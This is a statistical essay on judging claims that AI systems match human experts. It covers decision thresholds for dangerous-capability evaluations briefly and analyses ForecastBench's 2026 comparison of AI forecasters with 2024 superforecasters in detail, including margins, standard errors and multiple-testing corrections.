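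This objection holds when someone has to prove parity before giving a warning. It doesn't apply when the developer has to prove that the model is below the threshold, because a quick, imprecise test then leads to more caution. In that case, the person giving a warning has to show only that the evidence no longer rules out expert-level performance.

How much doubt should be enough depends on the costs. Suppose unnecessary precautions cost C, and missing precautions cost L if the model really is at expert level. If p is the probability that it is, precautions are worthwhile when

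p > C / (C + L)

If L is nine times C, the cut-off is 10%, and Apex 2.7 would need precautions in its strongest set-up but not in the other two. If L is 99 times C, the cut-off is 1%, and it would need them in all but the standard set-up. Neither calculation requires a statistically significant result.

This approach causes more false alarms. If the standard error is 5.9 points, about the same as in the Apex example, and a model is really 10 points below the experts, the evaluation would fail to show that the model is below them 48% of the time. Halving the standard error would cut this to 4%, but would take about four times as much data. The developer would have to collect that data, but can take the precautions in the meantime and drop them if the model proves to be below the threshold.

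When no human test is possible, *STREAM (ChemBio)* lets developers use another reference point, such as a threshold set by a panel of specialists. In its sample text, eight biosecurity experts agree that a score above 65% would be highly concerning. The interval for Apex 2.7's strongest set-up reaches 68.5%, so the developer could not rule out a score above that threshold either. The standard also calls for a prediction of how performance might improve over the next three to six months, which allows a warning before the model reaches the threshold.

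A model that is clearly below expert level can still be dangerous if it makes beginners much more capable. Testing for that requires an uplift study, which compares people who have the AI system with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. NIST's guidance on these studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), was released as a first draft in November, with comments open until 22 February 2027.

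## A full assessment: AI systems and superforecasters on ForecastBench

The July 2026 parity claim compares AI forecasts made in 2026 with superforecasters' forecasts made in July 2024. The two groups answered different questions, so the strength of the claim depends on how ForecastBench links their results and how much error the link adds.

### How ForecastBench scores forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) releases a new set of questions every two weeks. They all concern future events, so no model can have seen the answers in training (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2025).

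Each round has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. A program generates the dataset questions from public data series, for example whether the monthly number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. The market questions, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from forecasting sites like Polymarket and Metaculus. Forecasters answer each dataset question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead, but give only one forecast for each market question. On the leaderboard behind the parity claim, forecasters also see the market's forecast (the price) from about ten days before the deadline.

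ForecastBench uses the Brier score, where lower is better. An 80% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.04, and a 76% forecast scores 0.058. Raw scores aren't comparable when forecasters answer different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts the scores for question difficulty.

For market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due from the forecaster's Brier score. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their resolved market questions and the price scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster beat the price. This method compares people in 2024 fairly with AI systems in 2026 only if markets were equally hard to beat in both years.

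Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench instead fits a statistical model in which each score is the sum of the forecaster's typical error, the question's difficulty and chance. AI systems that answered both older and newer questions make it possible to compare forecasters from different periods. Suppose the superforecasters beat model A by 0.04 in 2024, model B beat A by 0.02 in 2025, and model C beat B by 0.02 in 2026. C then comes out level with the superforecasters, although they never answered the same question. If each of the three gaps has a standard error of 0.003, the final comparison has a standard error of 0.0052 (√3 × 0.003).

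The chain can also be biased, because a model knows less about current events as it ages. If that made A 0.005 worse by 2025, C would really be 0.005 behind the superforecasters. ForecastBench limits this bias by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

The overall score is the average of the dataset score and the market score.

### What margin the data could support

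FRI's one-sided p-values for the overall score were 0.41 for the leading system (from Cassi AI), 0.15 and 0.16 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The leading system has the largest p-value, so these evidently test whether each system trails the superforecasters. They correspond to deficits of 0.23 standard errors for Cassi AI and about 1.1 for Google DeepMind.

None of these deficits is statistically significant, but that doesn't establish equivalence, which requires showing that the gap is smaller than a chosen margin. FRI didn't specify a margin in its announcement. In an earlier FRI post, *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds called a gap of 0.017 between superforecasters and the best AI systems "substantial" and equated it with a little over a year of AI progress. A margin for parity should therefore be smaller than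 0.017.

The standard error of the difference on market questions can be estimated from intervals in an independent analysis. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous author who shared the code, gives these adjusted scores as of August:

| | Adjusted market score | 95% interval | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.0089 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.0086 |

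Cassi is ahead by 0.0047. The two sides answered different questions, so their errors are roughly independent and the standard error of the difference is

√( 0.0089² + 0.0086² ) = 0.0124

The 90% interval runs from 0.025 in Cassi's favour to 0.016 in the superforecasters' favour. The market data therefore support the claim that Cassi is not worse than the superforecasters only for margins above 0.016, and the claim that the two are equivalent only for margins above 0.025. A margin of 0.016 is about a year of progress at the rate Bastani and colleagues measured in 2025, and almost as large as the gap FRI called substantial.

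A comparison with drug trials also suggests that a margin of 0.016 is too wide. The margin in a trial has to be smaller than the old treatment's advantage over a placebo, or a useless drug could pass. Here the equivalent of a placebo is a forecaster who submits the market price on the due date. The superforecasters beat that price by only 0.0173, so a system that was 0.016 worse than they were would have almost no advantage over the market.

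The margin may also hide a larger gap on open questions. Dominus found that half of the market questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders considered them almost settled. If the two sides do equally well on those, a gap of 0.016 across all questions means a gap of about 0.03 on the rest.

Testing Cassi on more questions wouldn't reduce the smallest supportable margin by much. Even if Cassi's score were known exactly and equalled the superforecasters', error in their score alone would keep that margin at 0.014 (1.645 × 0.0086).

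For the overall score, the market half contributes a standard error of 0.0062 to the difference. If the errors in the two halves are independent, the dataset half can only increase that. Cassi's deficit of 0.23 standard errors then supports calling it "not worse" than the superforecasters if the allowed margin is about 0.012 or more. For Google DeepMind's entry, the margin would have to be at least 0.017, assuming its score is about as precise as Cassi's.

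The data give some support to FRI's word "likely". If all true differences were equally likely beforehand, the market scores imply a 65% chance that Cassi is better than the superforecasters' median, and an 85% chance that it is no more than 0.008 worse, which is about six months of progress. Both figures are too high if luck helped Cassi reach the top.

### The superforecasters of July 2024

FRI recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days and gave each 20 random questions from a set of 200. They forecast alone at first, but about halfway through they could see one another's forecasts and discuss them. Each question received at least three forecasts and about eight on average, and ForecastBench scores the median forecast.

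By August 2026, 57 of the 90 market questions in the set had resolved. The superforecasters also had 521 dataset results, but the set contained only about 110 dataset questions, so most of these results are scores for the same questions at different dates. Someone who misjudges a data series at 90 days will often misjudge it at 180 days too. If results for the same question had a correlation of 0.5, then with an average of 4.7 results per question, the 521 results would contain about as much information as 180 independent ones.

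Dominus resampled questions but not forecasters, so the interval of −0.0354 to −0.0016 leaves out the error from the choice of superforecasters.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions to businesses and governments, replied eight days after FRI's announcement. Its *Not So Fast* objects that FRI compared constantly improving AI systems with a snapshot of people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The company has an obvious commercial interest in the answer, but most of the objection is sound. It overstates how isolated the forecasters were, since they could confer in the second half. But according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, even a basic client project has 16 or more superforecasters per question, who can revise their forecasts as news arrives. A working team would probably have scored better than the 2024 median,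 though ForecastBench can't show by how much.

Using a median also makes the baseline harder to match in one respect. A reader of Bastani and colleagues pointed out that a crowd's median is usually more accurate than its individual members, so comparing it with a single model is unfair to the model. A system that equals the median probably beats a typical superforecaster working alone. The objection applies less to Cassi, whose system also combines forecasts from several models.

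Good Judgment questions what the benchmark represents, because some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, resemble dataset questions more than the unusual political problems that its clients bring. AI developers also now know the sources and templates of the dataset questions, which were new to the superforecasters in 2024. More data of the same kind would not fix either problem.

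The company's own evidence for human superiority is weaker than its criticism. It says AI has not equalled superforecasters in its client work, but concedes that the sample is small. It also cites the large leads of Metaculus' professionals, but Wilson reported that the measured lead had almost vanished by summer 2026. In November, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reported a Brier score of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, with one of the 16 races still undecided. If this lead of 0.015 varied from race to race as much as the superforecasters' lead over the market price did on ForecastBench, its standard error would be 0.016. Senate races also tend to swing together, which would raise the standard error further.

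FRI itself warned in its announcement that the link to the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, that results could shift as more questions resolved, and that the overlapping intervals were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

### 527 entries against the market

ForecastBench tests many AI systems every two weeks. One respondent to an FRI survey, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

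Early results have already misled people. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on FRI's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. By mid-April, three of them had dropped below. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. Luck in individual entries is less likely to explain so many at once, but an error in the shared human baseline still could.

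Dominus tested whether 527 entries, including the superforecasters' median, beat the market price. Each entry had at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction that held the false discovery rate at 5%, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

Oddly, fewer entries were significantly worse before the correction (437) than after it (442). This is probably because the uncorrected test allowed a 2.5% chance of error in each direction, while the corrected test was one-sided. When most entries fail, the Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off rises almost to the full 5%, here to 0.05 × 442/527, or 4.2%. The cut-off for beating the price stays very strict. It starts at 0.05/527, or about 0.0001, and the smallest p-value was Cassi's 0.004.

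Dominus says that the 442 did worse than the price they were shown, but the adjusted scores use the price on the due date, which is about ten days newer. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer one had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. A system that copied the price in its prompt would therefore look 0.0076 worse than "the market" only because its price was older, and some of the 442 may have done little more than that. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 scored no better than the price forecasters saw, and 239 scored no better than the newer price. Most entries still fail against the older price, but there would be fewer statistically significant failures.

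### Two entries that others had named

Cassi and the superforecasters had the two smallest p-values for beating the price, 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus doesn't correct either for multiple comparisons because FRI, in its announcement, and Good Judgment, in its reply, had already singled them out. With only two planned tests, the Bonferroni cut-off would be 0.025, and both would pass.

This argument works for the superforecasters, who have been ForecastBench's human baseline since 2024. It is weaker for Cassi, which FRI named because it was already leading, partly on the same questions Dominus later tested. Dominus found 90 entries that were not significantly worse than the price. If all 90 were exactly as good as the price and their errors were independent, we would expect the best to lead it by about 2.5 standard errors by chance, which is Cassi's lead. Cassi's result would stay significant after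 a Bonferroni correction for up to 12 entries, but not for 90. Testing Cassi on new questions can settle whether its lead is real.

The superforecasters' result is also limited, because it comes from 57 questions asked on one date. If those questions fell into groups of three with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the standard error would rise by about a quarter, and their lead over the price would fall from 2.0 standard errors to 1.6.

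A second analysis supports the view that the 2024 superforecasters had information the market price didn't reflect. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), from Vaticinus Research, whose authors develop forecasting systems, measured how much combining a forecast with the market price improves on the price alone. Adding the superforecasters' forecasts raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 9% on average. Adding those of leading AI models raised it by about 0.1%, with no improvement between 2024 and 2026. The superforecasters' figure comes from the same single round, so it is not independent confirmation. Systems that do their own research did slightly better than plain models, and Cassi's system also does its own research.

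Many AI systems get most of their score on market questions from the market price in the prompt. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. When FRI ran its own models without the price, their typical score was 51.5, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. With the price, their typical score was 68.1, but copying the price would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters also saw the price, and some referred to it in their explanations, so including it doesn't make the comparison unfair, but it does make a score close to theirs weak evidence of similar skill.

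### Why the superforecasters' score fell

In April 2026, the superforecasters had a market score of 80.3 on the leaderboard. By August it was 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. The leaderboard uses the Brier Index, which turns the Brier score into a scale where higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × ( 1 − √Brier score )

For market questions, the Brier score in this formula is the adjusted score plus the market's average Brier score over all resolved questions. That average rose by 37% in four months as harder questions resolved, so the same adjusted score produced a lower index for every forecaster.

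| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Market's average Brier score | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Best AI system's adjusted score | 0.002 | −0.022 |
| Best AI system's index | 75.8 | 76.6 |

The human score stayed the same between the two dates, while the best AI system went from slightly worse than the market price to clearly ahead of it. Comparing the two published indexes would give the impression that the people got much worse and the AI systems barely improved, because the average changed. That change cannot affect the order of forecasters on a given date, but it makes comparisons between indexes from different dates misleading.

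These figures agree with FRI's formula and with the scores that Good Judgment quoted in April. For example, adding August's average of 0.0769 to an adjusted score of −0.0173 gives 0.0596, which the formula converts to 75.6. This confirms the scoring, but checking the 527 significance tests would require rerunning Dominus' code on the forecasts.

### What a new round could settle

FRI planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026, but had published no results by early December. When Alexander wrote in November that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans, the latest ForecastBench evidence was still the July announcement.

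In a new round, people and AI systems could answer the same questions in the same weeks. This would remove both the ageing baseline and the chain of intermediate models, but the round would need to be larger than the last one. The superforecasters' adjusted scores had a standard deviation of about 0.065 per question. If an AI system's scores vary as much and have a correlation of 0.5 with theirs, the difference also has a standard deviation of about 0.065. For an 80% chance of showing that the AI system is "not worse", the round would then need about 100 resolved market questions with a margin of 0.016, or about 410 with a margin of 0.008. The 2024 round produced 57 in two years. FRI could reach 410 sooner by using more questions with early closing dates, but the result would then be weak evidence about long-range forecasting.

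Without a margin fixed in advance, the evidence can't yet support the claim "no worse than superforecasters". Because Cassi ranked first in a large field, its result also calls for more caution than its interval shows. The strongest claim the evidence supports is that, on market questions, ForecastBench did not distinguish the leading AI system from the median forecast of superforecasters in July 2024, and the system's Brier score could be anywhere from 0.029 better to 0.020 worse.
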